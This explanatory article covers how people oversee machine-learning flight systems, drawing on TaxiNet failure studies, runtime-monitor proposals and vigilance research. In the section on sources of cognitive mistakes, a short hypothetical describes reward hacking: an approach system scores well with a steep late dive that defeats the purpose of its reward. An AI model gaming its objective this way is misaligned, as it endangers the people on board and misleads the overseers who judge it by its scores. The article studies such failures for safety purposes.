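# Human monitoring of machine-learning flight systems: noticing wrong decisions and taking back control

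## What is the overseer of a machine-learning flight system asked to do?

A machine-learning flight system, or learned flight system, is software that flies or directs an aircraft using behaviour learned from data or in simulation rather than rules written by engineers. In 2026 such software flies test fighters and uncrewed combat aircraft, and companies are developing it for private and commercial flying. A person, the overseer, usually remains responsible for the flight. The overseer may sit in the cockpit or at a console on the ground, and has to notice when the system goes wrong and do something about it.

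Pilots already train for engine failures and frozen instruments. A machine-learning system adds another kind of problem, the cognitive mistake, in which the system perceives, judges or chooses wrongly even though its hardware and code are working as built. Because nothing has broken, a failure light may not come on.

### What an autopilot does

A machine-learning flight system can be compared with an ordinary autopilot, which has two parts according to the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, the US aviation regulator's chapter for pilots of modern light aircraft. The flight director is a computer that uses airspeed, altitude, heading and navigation signals to work out the pitch and bank the aircraft needs. Servos, which are electromechanical devices, then move the control surfaces. The pilot sets the goal, for example by turning a knob to 270 and engaging heading mode to fly a heading of 270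 degrees. The flight director compares 270 with the present heading and bank angle and chooses a direction of turn and a bank of usually no more than 30 degrees. The servos then roll the aircraft.

No part of this chain checks whether 270 is a sensible heading. In heading mode, the autopilot does not follow any route the pilot has programmed and holds the heading until the fuel runs out. If the pilot selects a climb rate that the engine lacks the power to sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall, where the wing no longer gives enough lift. The aircraft has then left its flight envelope, the range of speeds, loads, attitudes and altitudes within which it can fly safely.

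Even here, the pilot still has to supervise. The FAA tells pilots to confirm on the panel that the selected mode has engaged, check that the aircraft is following the intended track, and be ready to fly by hand if the autopilot fails or someone has misprogrammed it. It also tells them either to leave the autopilot alone or to switch it off. Pilots who tried to "help" an engaged autopilot have sometimes caused it to trim to its limit, and more than a few of those flights ended in a crash.

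Crews also get confused by this fairly simple machinery. CAAS (2018), Singapore's aviation regulator, noted that they can lose track of which mode is active, or misunderstand how a mode interacts with the phase of flight, and then mismanage the aircraft's speed and height. But the autopilot displays its target, so someone who knows the mode and the target can predict what the aircraft should do next and see when it does something else.

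### How a learned system differs

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain that data determine how a learned component behaves, whereas instructions determine how a classical algorithm behaves. An engineer checking an autopilot can read a requirement, such as a maximum bank angle in heading mode, and then read the code that is supposed to meet it. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, observes that a learned component has only training data, with no explicit requirements, and that its workings are opaque.

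Testing does not make up for this, and Rushby's arithmetic shows why. US guidance for large aircraft asks for no catastrophic failure in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type, which comes to about 10⁹ flight hours. Developers can test for perhaps 10⁵. If a system gets through 10⁵ hours without failing, the chance that it gets through another 10⁵ is only about one half, and on that evidence alone the chance of 10⁹ is negligible. For conventional software, engineers cover the distance by scrutinising requirements, design and code until they have good reason to believe that no faults remain. A learned system leaves them much less to scrutinise. Some mistakes will presumably survive the tests, then, and a human overseer is one answer to them. (Rushby's own answer is a second, simpler piece of software that checks the first.)

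A pilot using an autopilot can compare what the aircraft is doing with the number on the panel. If a learned system picks the manoeuvre itself, there may be no such number, and the overseer has to judge independently what the aircraft ought to be doing.

### How developers train one

In supervised learning, developers start from examples labelled with the right answer. For a camera system that finds runways, each example would pair an image *x* with the runway's true position *u*. Delseny and colleagues describe the task as learning a function *h*, with adjustable parameters *θ*, that comes as close as possible to the true relation between inputs and answers. The training program adjusts *θ* to shrink the loss, a number that measures how far the function's answers are from the labels. Some of the system's error arises because the examples are only a sample of what the camera will see, so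 the function that best fits the training images may not be the best one over a real airfield. Delseny and colleagues limit their analysis to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, as a reasonable first step towards certification.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical reward instead of labelled answers. It acts, usually in a simulator, receives a reward that depends on the results, and changes so as to collect more reward over the long run. *Autonomy for the World*, the American company Shield AI's account of its own work, describes agents that fight millions of simulated dogfights a day, with the best of them facing ever stronger opponents in a league. Real flight did not match the simulator exactly, and in early test flights the agent closed too aggressively on the other aircraft when lining up a gunshot. Test pilots suggested a rule of thumb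 that ties closing speed to range, and the engineers added that constraint to the training. They made such changes from one flight to the next, which improves the software but makes it harder to monitor, because what the overseer learned about its behaviour on one flight may not hold on the next.

### Where learned systems fly in 2026

Most flying by machine-learning systems is military. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 with a pilot aboard. Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that the X-62A, an older F-16 testbed, had guided itself into intercept positions against a T-38 jet.

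Other aircraft have no one on board. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes an early case, which used algorithms that the service's research laboratory had refined over millions of hours of simulation. The service's current project is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, an uncrewed jet that takes direction from a human pilot or operator. Shield AI's software, Hivemind, first flew on a CCA in February, according to the company's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that by November it was flying several CCAs in formation and through air-combat tactics beyond visual range. It is hard to tell how much of that flying is learned, since Shield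 AI describes reinforcement learning as one of several techniques, used where appropriate.

The evidence for small drones is more limited. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Shield AI, ST Engineering join forces on fine-tuning drone swarms*, reported a plan to use AI to improve how drones work with one another and with people. This AI would handle coordination, so each drone could still fly on a conventional autopilot.

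Civil projects are at an earlier stage. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) found more than a dozen companies working on AI products for the cockpit. Most of the work Siff describes is in general aviation (private and other light flying), though some companies are aiming at transport-category aircraft, the certification class that includes airliners and large freighters. Merlin, a Boston company, plans for its Merlin Pilot to start as an assistant that monitors the flight as a second pilot would, and later to fly autonomously. Daedalean's PilotEye only advises the pilot, using cameras to detect hazards and help avoid collisions. This puts it close to what EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, calls Level 1, AI that enhances human capabilities. Such a product can mislead pilots or make them complacent, but its wrong advice doesn't change the aircraft's flight path unless someone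 acts on it.

### Approving, watching, or directing from elsewhere

How much the overseer can do depends on whether the human or the system has to act first. In one arrangement, the system waits for a human to approve each action, as with weapon release on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a YFQ-44A firing a missile at a digital target. Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, and the aircraft then runs the firing sequence by itself within limits the pilot has set.

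Requiring the operator's approval can be the safest arrangement, provided the operator has the time and information to refuse. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that a person whose job is to approve a computation already made may add only the appearance of oversight to an automated process. Software that adjusts the flight controls many times a second also cannot wait for approval of each adjustment.

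With a human on the loop, the system acts without asking for approval while a person watches and can stop it. In DARPA's F-16, for example, the pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and uses a switch to move between human and AI control. An overseer like this, who is aboard a test aircraft and can disconnect the system and fly, is called a safety pilot. If a human on the loop looks away, the system keeps acting unchecked, whereas an aircraft that needs an operator's approval for each action would wait.

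In the last arrangement, the human is remote or absent. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that in October an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives in flight to an uncrewed FQ-44. A pilot in that position has another aircraft to fly, cannot feel what the uncrewed one is doing, and can reach it only by radio link. If the link drops, the uncrewed aircraft has no overseer until the link returns. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm with no real means of preventing it.

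The arrangements can coexist on one aircraft. A CCA waits for a human before it fires but not before it banks, so whether a human is in charge depends on the function.

### Monitoring, intervening and handover

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity to reduce risk, in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Manheim and Homewood would call intervention during operation "control" and keep "oversight" mostly for later review and governance, but the cockpit work is the same. Gaube and colleagues treat handover, when a human takes over from a system that has failed or reached the limit of its competence, as one of the ways oversight can succeed. In aviation it is better to count handover as a third part of the job, alongside monitoring and intervening, because an aircraft cannot stop while the human prepares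 to fly it.

A hypothetical flight shows the order in which the parts of the overseer's task occur. A freight company operates a small turboprop with one pilot aboard and a machine-learning system that finds the runway by camera and flies the approach. The system has made nine hundred good landings. One night after rain, the wet taxiway beside the runway shines under the airport lights, and the system lines the aircraft up with the taxiway instead of the runway.

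**Monitoring.** The pilot now needs situation awareness, or knowledge of what the aircraft and its surroundings are doing, what that means, and what will happen next. At 1,000 feet the pilot knows that the aircraft is descending smoothly at a steady speed with its wings level. The pilot still has to realize that it is pointing at a taxiway and will land among taxiing aircraft in under two minutes. The smooth descent doesn't help the pilot realize this. Neither does the system's record, because in nine hundred good landings a careful look out of the window has never revealed a problem. Unless the display marks what the camera has identified as the runway, the pilot can discover the mistake only by finding the runway independently.

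**Intervening.** An intervention is any act by which the overseer overrides, corrects or disconnects the system. Suppose that at 600 feet, about a minute from touchdown, the pilot notices that the edge lights ahead are blue, the colour for taxiways, instead of white, the colour for runways. The pilot could steer the system back to the runway, command it to climb away, or disconnect it. Gaube and colleagues point out that intervening requires both an understanding that action is necessary and the means to act. The pilot has the means, a button under the thumb, but is less certain to understand that action is necessary, because the system's record gives the pilot some reason to doubt their own eyes first, and the pilot cannot ask the system what it has seen. A pilot who intervenes too readily will also break off good approaches, which adds risk to flights that the system was handling correctly.

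**Handover** is the passage of control from system to human, from the first cue until the human has the aircraft stable. Here the first cue is the blue lights, and the pilot presses the button some fifteen seconds later, at about 450 feet. The pilot now has the controls, but the aircraft is still sinking at low power, with its trim where the system left it. The pilot has to feel out how it is flying, add power, hold the nose straight as the propeller pulls it to one side, and start a climb. Two human pilots would have handed over control in words. Rushby describes the routine, "your airplane" and "my airplane", and contrasts it with present automation, which disengages without warning when things get difficult and leaves the pilot to deal with the problem. The learned system in this flight does not disengage. It would have flown a tidy approach to the taxiway, so the pilot has to take control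 from it, without a briefing and perhaps without having flown an approach by hand for months, because the system fails so rarely that the pilot has seldom needed to.

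## What does a wrong decision by a learned flight system look like from the cockpit?

A wrong decision by a learned flight system often looks like normal flying. The controls respond, the displays work, and the aircraft may move smoothly towards the wrong place. The overseer has to notice the mistake from the flight path or, if the cockpit has one, from a display of what the system has perceived.

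### Broken parts, bad code and wrong decisions

A component fault usually triggers a warning. Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers, describes the 2009 loss of an Air France airliner. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disengaged. The warning alerted the crew at once that something was wrong, but they never seemed to understand that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people aboard died.

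The Lion Air crash of 2018 comes closer to a cognitive mistake. Software pushed the nose down some 20 times because it received wrong readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. The software was working as designed and did not disengage. But the error began in a sensor, and a comparison with another sensor can expose that kind of error. In a cognitive mistake, the camera may deliver a good image that the software misinterprets. Other instruments can reveal the mistake only if one of them measures the same thing in another way.

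A programming error is a wrong instruction, so it repeats whenever the same conditions return. Engineers can reproduce it, and an operator can warn crews about it. A trained network with frozen parameters also gives the same output for the same image, but a pilot never meets exactly the same image twice. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest that engineers ask, among other questions, whether an AI system's unacceptable outputs have a persistent structure (bias) and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly (stability). A pilot can learn to expect a bias, such as poor performance at dawn, but can't learn to anticipate an unstable output by looking out of the window.

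### Four sources of cognitive mistakes

The simplest cause of a wrong decision is misperception. The system estimates the aircraft's position from an image, and a controller acts on the estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the controller responds correctly to a position the aircraft isn't in. The freight aircraft that lined up with a wet taxiway is an example. The overseer sees a steady, well-flown correction towards the wrong line, but sees it late, because the path begins to look odd only after the estimate has gone wrong and the controls have moved.

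Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and the conditions it is used in. Training constrains a system's behaviour only near its examples. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a flight simulator demonstration of this problem. The researchers trained a network on 40,000 runway images, all from clear mornings, then had it guide a taxiing aircraft while bad weather built up over five seconds. The network's estimates became much worse in heavy weather.

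A learned flight system may give no sign that its decision is wrong. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report that Honeywell and the research institute SRI wrote for NASA, warn that a learned system in unfamiliar conditions can perform badly and still rate its own performance as good. Conventional neural networks provide no principled measure of how uncertain their outputs are. A pilot may still notice fog or nightfall before it affects the system. But Alves and colleagues add that a change in light or a slightly different crop of the image can also change a network's output, and a pilot might not notice either. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that engineers should therefore judge how well the whole robot copes with unfamiliar inputs,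 instead of studying the learned model alone.

A badly chosen objective produces mistakes even when perception is perfect. Alves and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In a negative side effect, the objective covers one task and leaves out the surroundings, so the system may disturb anything the developers forgot to mention. In reward hacking, the system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. Suppose developers reward an approach system for crossing the start of the runway at the right height and speed. A steep, late dive that levels out just in time would score as well as a steady descent, so the performance figures would still look excellent. The overseer would see the system fly, without hesitation, a manoeuvre that no instructor teaches. This might happen on the first flight, or only when air traffic control keeps the aircraft high and the dive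 becomes worthwhile.

The remaining source is the gap between simulation and flight. A system trained in a simulator learns the simulator's physics and imagery, including their errors. If the simulated aircraft responds to the controls faster than the real one, the system's corrections will overshoot in flight. The overseer would see the aircraft weave about its intended path or, as in Shield AI's early flights, get too close to something. This is also a distribution shift, introduced by the developers. Much of it should appear in the first real flights, as simulation differences did on the X-62A, when a safety pilot is aboard and looking for it, whereas a shift caused by weather may not appear for years.

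### TaxiNet

Several research groups have studied the same small example of misperception, so its mistakes are unusually well documented. TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing developed for a DARPA project. It helps steer an aircraft on the ground, where mistakes are slower and easier to follow than in the air. A camera on the right wing of a Cessna Caravan looks forward, and from each image the network estimates two numbers, the distance *p* from the centreline in metres and the angle *θ* between the aircraft's nose and the centreline in degrees. An ordinary controller then sets the steering angle. *SAVER* (2024), which uses TaxiNet to test a verification method, gives the formula as

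steering angle = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*.

If the aircraft is 4 metres to one side of the line and pointing straight ahead, the controller should steer about 3 degrees back towards the line. If the network outputs zero for the offset, *p*, the controller steers zero degrees because it has no other source of information, and the aircraft continues 4 metres off the line.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.185 metres sideways and 7.86 degrees in heading. The heading error may be more serious, because in the formula above it has the same effect as a sideways error of about 4.7 metres. However, the two studies may not have used identical versions of the network.

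The network did best on the centreline, probably because most of its training images came from there. When Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the positions into five bands, the network classified 84% of the central images correctly but only 25% of those from the far-left band. It placed 152 of those 398 far-left images on the centreline, so a display of its estimate would have reassured a pilot near the edge of the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the network does not make the blatant error of mistaking left for right. That is almost true for position, where their table shows the network choosing the wrong side of the line in 8 of 7,024 off-centre images. It is not true for heading, because the network classed 211 of the 1,972 images taken with the aircraft pointing right as pointing left, and another 744 as straight.

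In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested the whole system in more than 4,000 runs on X-Plane, a flight simulator. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Each run lasted 30 seconds, with random weather and a random daylight hour, and started up to 8 metres and 30 degrees off the line. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and stay there. It passed in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. In the other 36% or so, it stayed on the runway but broke the requirement, which a pilot might take for slightly sloppy taxiing.

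Some of the causes were easy to guess. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,400 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the painted lines. But it also did badly at two or three in the afternoon under a clear sky, when the runway was bright and the markings were sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run passed, which showed that the network had caused all the failures.

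*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) describes a failure that would be even harder to foresee. In the morning, from certain positions on the right of the runway, the network mistook a painted side marking for the centreline, and the aircraft steered towards it and off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied normally. It also taxied normally from there at night, because the marking was too dark to register. Further along the runway, the aircraft taxied normally in the morning but ran off at night because the centreline was too dim. A pilot who relaxed by day and concentrated after dark would therefore have been unprepared for the marking failure. Random testing took 145 runs on average to find that failure once.

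The simulated aircraft in Chakraborty and Bansal's study taxis at 5 metres per second. If it points 10 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts sideways at about 0.9 metres per second. It takes roughly ten seconds to drift from 1.5 metres off the line, where Boeing's tolerance ends, to 10 metres, where Chakraborty and Bansal count it as off the runway. The pilot therefore has at most about ten seconds between the first sign of a mistake and the last moment at which recovery is possible. A taxiing pilot can at least brake, whereas an aircraft on approach at 120 knots covers about 600 metres in the same time.

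Ordinary tests can miss a weakness in a learned controller. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a much smaller taxiing network and first tested it in 400 simulated runs under four kinds of cloud. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.287 metres from the centreline and never more than 1.015 metres away. They then used an algorithm to search for the most harmful small changes in brightness. When each pixel could change by 2.8% of the brightness range, the algorithm drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 images, taken a second apart. At 2.7% it found no way to do so. Random changes of up to 3.5% never pushed the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline. The network was weakest where the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. A real taxiway is very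 unlikely to produce the worst possible sequence of images, so these results don't show how often the weakness would matter.

Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on a wider range of conditions, with extra images of the runway intersection. The pass rate rose to 86%, and the aircraft left the runway in only 0.5% of runs. But it still strayed several metres at the intersection, and over the rest of the runway it did worse than versions retrained without the extra intersection images. In another attempt, they added intersection images to the training of a retrained network that had passed 82% of its runs, and its pass rate fell to 73%. Someone monitoring the system may therefore have to relearn where it goes wrong after it is retrained.

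Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough, and point out that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. Their results also depend on the simulator. X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%, so a test in "light rain" would have shown dry weather. Julian and colleagues say a real taxiway would add skid marks and reflective puddles, and they leave trials on a real aircraft to future work.

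Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, for example in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). Boeing (2025) has tested automatic taxiing on a real Caravan with pilots aboard, largely hands off. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, says the system is based on machine learning and the demonstrations were part of a project with EASA. A taxiing system for a real airport needs to do more than TaxiNet, which estimates only the offset from a centreline and cannot tell where on the airport the aircraft is (*Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*, 2026). TaxiNet could therefore follow the wrong runway with an error of zero.

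### Is "cognitive" the right word?

TaxiNet turns pixels into two numbers and has no concept of a runway, so calling its errors cognitive is arguably misleading. This can matter in practice, because a pilot who imagines the network as a person looking out of the window will expect it to fail when a person would, in fog or darkness, and won't expect a shadow on a clear afternoon to cause trouble. Alves and colleagues report that changing a few pixels can switch an image classifier's answer from "stop sign" to "birdcage" while people see no difference in the picture. They take this as a hint that the classifier responds to completely different features from the ones people use.

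Still, the term can be useful without implying that the network thinks. It places the error after the sensor and before the controls, in the part of the job that a pilot would otherwise do by looking and deciding. Fremont and colleagues located TaxiNet's errors there by replacing the network's estimates with true values. "Malfunction" would suggest a broken part, and "bug" would lead an engineer to look for a faulty line of code that doesn't exist. The term is worth keeping, provided nobody uses it to predict how the network will fail.

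### Unusual but correct

A manoeuvre that surprises the pilot is not necessarily a mistake. If a learned system turns early during an approach, it may have detected another aircraft that the pilot has not seen, or its estimate of the runway's position may be wrong. The pilot sees the same early turn in both cases and has no selected heading to check it against. Waiting to find out leaves less time to correct a mistake, but taking over might steer the aircraft back towards the other one.

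Even experts with plenty of time find such judgements difficult. The evidence comes from air traffic control, not cockpits, and the software was not machine-learned. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), instructors marked two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, much as they mark trainees at NATS, the British air traffic control company. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes that meet safety requirements.

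Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises from the trainees' final assessment. An instructor watched each run, graded four competencies on a scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report explaining the grades. A separate assessor read the reports and decided whether each competency was satisfactory overall. The developers revised Hawk after the first round and entered it again seven months later.

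| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In January, Hawk failed to get some aircraft to the altitudes agreed with the neighbouring sectors, and its plans were short-term. These faults were easy to see. Its safety faults were harder to spot, because neither agent ever let two aircraft get closer than the rules allow, which is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. NATS teaches controllers to *ensure* separation, by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows and whatever the wind or the pilots' reaction times. The assessor counted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six cases in which it failed to ensure separation, all of which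 someone checking only the distances would have missed. In a cockpit, too, a good landing can follow a bad decision, so an overseer who judges a system only by outcomes may trust it when it has just been lucky.

Falcon shows the opposite difficulty. It scored perfectly on coordination because its developers had built the agreed exit conditions into the problem as a constraint. It scored lower than Hawk on controlling, partly because it used highly optimised paths rather than the orderly, repeatable methods that NATS teaches. Unfamiliar paths have a real drawback, since other people find them harder to predict, but some of Falcon's may still have been perfectly good.

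Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agreed with one another. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. They agreed as closely about the agents as about the trainees. This is respectable agreement, but the instructors were trained examiners who watched for half an hour and did not have to recover an aircraft, whereas a pilot may have only ten seconds to judge what the system is doing.

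### If the system replaces the copilot

When a human copilot does something odd, the captain can ask why. Alves and colleagues examine what would happen if an "increasingly autonomous" system replaced one of the two pilots. They suggest that second opinions may be the main reason for having two pilots, so the system would have to question doubtful commands and explain any action the pilot had not ordered. It might also have to change the pilot's mind. In several crashes, including that of an Air India flight in 1978, the pilot flying held to a wrong assessment despite strong evidence and the crew's objections, and an explanation written for a neutral reader would probably not have helped.

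Alves and colleagues use the term "authority surprise" for an action by one crew member that the others did not expect, such as a sudden change of flight path by the system. A cognitive mistake and a justified avoidance manoeuvre would both look like this. They also want the system never to disengage, because a single pilot might be fighting a cockpit fire when it happens. In the Air France case, such a system could have offered to hold pitch and thrust steady while the crew looked for the problem. This is sensible, but it would deprive the pilot of a warning, since an autopilot's disengagement is at least a sign that something is wrong.

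Alves, Rushby and colleagues propose several checks to make up for this. One is to learn a compact description of the training data and test in flight whether the current input falls within it. Rushby adds a check that outputs change smoothly over time, since a stop sign should not turn into a birdcage for one frame and back again. He presented these as ideas still to be tried, without evidence that they work. They look only partly adequate for TaxiNet's failures. The first check might well flag the runway intersection, but it could easily pass the side marking on a clear morning, because the scene is ordinary. The smoothness check would pass any estimate that is steadily wrong.

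Alves and colleagues rely most on a separate runtime monitor, which compares the state of the whole aircraft with a model of safe flight. For instance, deciding when to retract the landing gear may take complex logic, but the monitor needs only a simple rule that the gear should be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in emergencies. The pilot could override an alarm and also record a disagreement with the system for engineers to study later. A rule about staying on the runway is harder to check. The monitor would need its own way of finding the runway, because it would repeat TaxiNet's mistakes if it used TaxiNet's estimates.

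They also work out how good the monitor must be. They bound the risk per hour by

c₁ × *F* × *m* + c₂ × *a*,

where *F* is the probability that the aircraft gets into danger, *m* the probability that the monitor misses it, *a* the probability of a false alarm, and c₁ and c₂ the costs of a missed danger and a false alarm. For catastrophic failures, *F* × *m* has to be around 10⁻⁹ per hour. They suggest that *m* should be at most 0.1, a figure they admit to plucking from the air, and this would allow *F* to be 10⁻⁸. They also want *a* to be no more than about 10⁻⁴, or one false alarm per aircraft per year, because pilots who hear too many will stop heeding the real ones. They call the combination demanding. *F* already includes the human pilot's failures as well as the machine's, so in the one case in ten that the monitor misses, the pilot has missed the danger too or has failed to deal with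 it.

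## How well do people watch a system that almost never fails?

People are poor at watching a reliable system, even when they are experts and know that someone is observing them. They miss things for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. Another is automation complacency, in which people check a system less than its possible failures warrant because it has been reliable. A third is that when mistakes are very rare, most signs of a mistake are false alarms, so even a fresh and diligent overseer has some reason to let a faint one pass.

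The pilot of the freight aircraft that lined up with a wet taxiway could miss the mistake in any of these ways. After a long flight, the pilot might look at the blue lights without registering them. After nine hundred good landings by the system, the pilot might have got into the habit of reading a chart during the approach instead of looking out. Or the pilot might notice that the lights look blue but decide that rain on the windscreen is a likelier explanation than the system failing to find the runway. Rest would help in the first case, but it would do little in the second and nothing in the third.

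### Detection falls during a watch

Norman Mackworth ran the first major laboratory studies of watchkeeping in the 1940s. As Noyes recounts in a short history of the subject, Mackworth designed a clock test to assess vigilance in British military personnel. They watched a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps, and had to report the occasional double step. As time went on, they caught fewer double steps and took longer to report them.

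*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. It presents results from three laboratories in which signals came about 30 times an hour. The three groups of watchers at first detected roughly 85%, 72% and 67% of the signals. The best group fell to about 75%, and the other two fell to just over 50% within two hours. A mature flight system might go months without a mistake, so these percentages cannot be applied directly to the cockpit.

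Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. A 1997 proposal was that people drift into mindlessness and withdraw their effort from a dull task. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested this by asking watchers about their workload and stress. They concluded that watching is hard work and that people cannot sustain the effort. However, Hamann and Carstengerdes (2024) found that mind wandering increased during a 90-minute simulated flight, from 11% in the first block to 29% in the last. Their participants, 31 students with no flying experience, made course changes and monitored the altitude while an autopilot did everything else. Both accounts could be right, since a tired mind may be more likely to wander, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that any one explanation will cover all the results.

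Researchers also disagree about what exactly gets worse. Since the early 1960s, they have described the decline in detection with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people decide whether a signal is present. Suppose each check of an approach leaves the pilot with an impression of how wrong it looks. Good approaches sometimes look a little wrong and mistaken ones sometimes look fine, so the impressions from the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how wrong an approach has to look before the pilot acts. Pilots can catch fewer mistaken approaches because *d*′ shrinks, because the criterion rises, or because they have stopped looking altogether, which researchers call a lapse.

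Researchers have disagreed about whether watchers lose sensitivity over time or only adopt a stricter criterion for responding. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the field in 1977 and found that a stricter criterion was the consistent result and a loss of sensitivity was unusual. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. David Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of this loss might be an illusion. When watchers who already raise almost no false alarms become more cautious, their correct detections fall but their false alarms have no room to fall, so the usual formulas show a loss of sensitivity. In their experiment, people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals, and some lists included other creatures as lures. When the researchers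 compared responses to targets and lures alone, people had become more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart.

Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the measured losses are artefacts, but not all. A 2021 study by Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses together. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger set of data, they again found more lapses but no evidence of lower sensitivity. A cockpit designer's choice of remedy depends on the cause. A clearer display would make mistakes easier to see, but it would not help a pilot who has stopped looking. A pilot who sees the mistake and hesitates may need a different rule about when to act.

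Part of the decrement may also occur because signals are rare. In 1978 Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that watchers tend to expect too many signals at first, then report fewer as they learn how seldom signals come. If so, some of the decrement would occur even if nobody got tired.

### A steady record reduces checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the first experiment to show complacency affecting performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered, managed the fuel, and backed up an automated routine that was supposed to detect malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

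After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. Some of them had automation that was poor throughout, so a good record cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps steady behaviour makes people feel they know what the system will do. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they had other work to do. This is a good reason to distinguish complacency from the vigilance decrement, which occurs in people who have nothing to do but watch.

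Failures in that experiment were still common. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to cockpit conditions by giving people a single automation failure to find. People with a demanding set of tasks were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than early, so complacency and the vigilance decrement can act together.

The result for varying reliability probably doesn't carry over to learned flight systems, even though their reliability can change when developers retrain them. People in the experiment could notice the variation because the automation failed often enough to show it. A pilot who flies a few hundred approaches a year won't notice a system going from one mistake in 5,000 approaches to one in 20,000 and back.

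### What pilots miss

Airlines have relied on formal monitoring since 1972, when an Eastern Air Lines crew focused on a faulty indicator light and let their aircraft descend into the Florida Everglades. After the crash, one pilot flew while the other was assigned to monitor and make set calls as the aircraft approached each assigned altitude.

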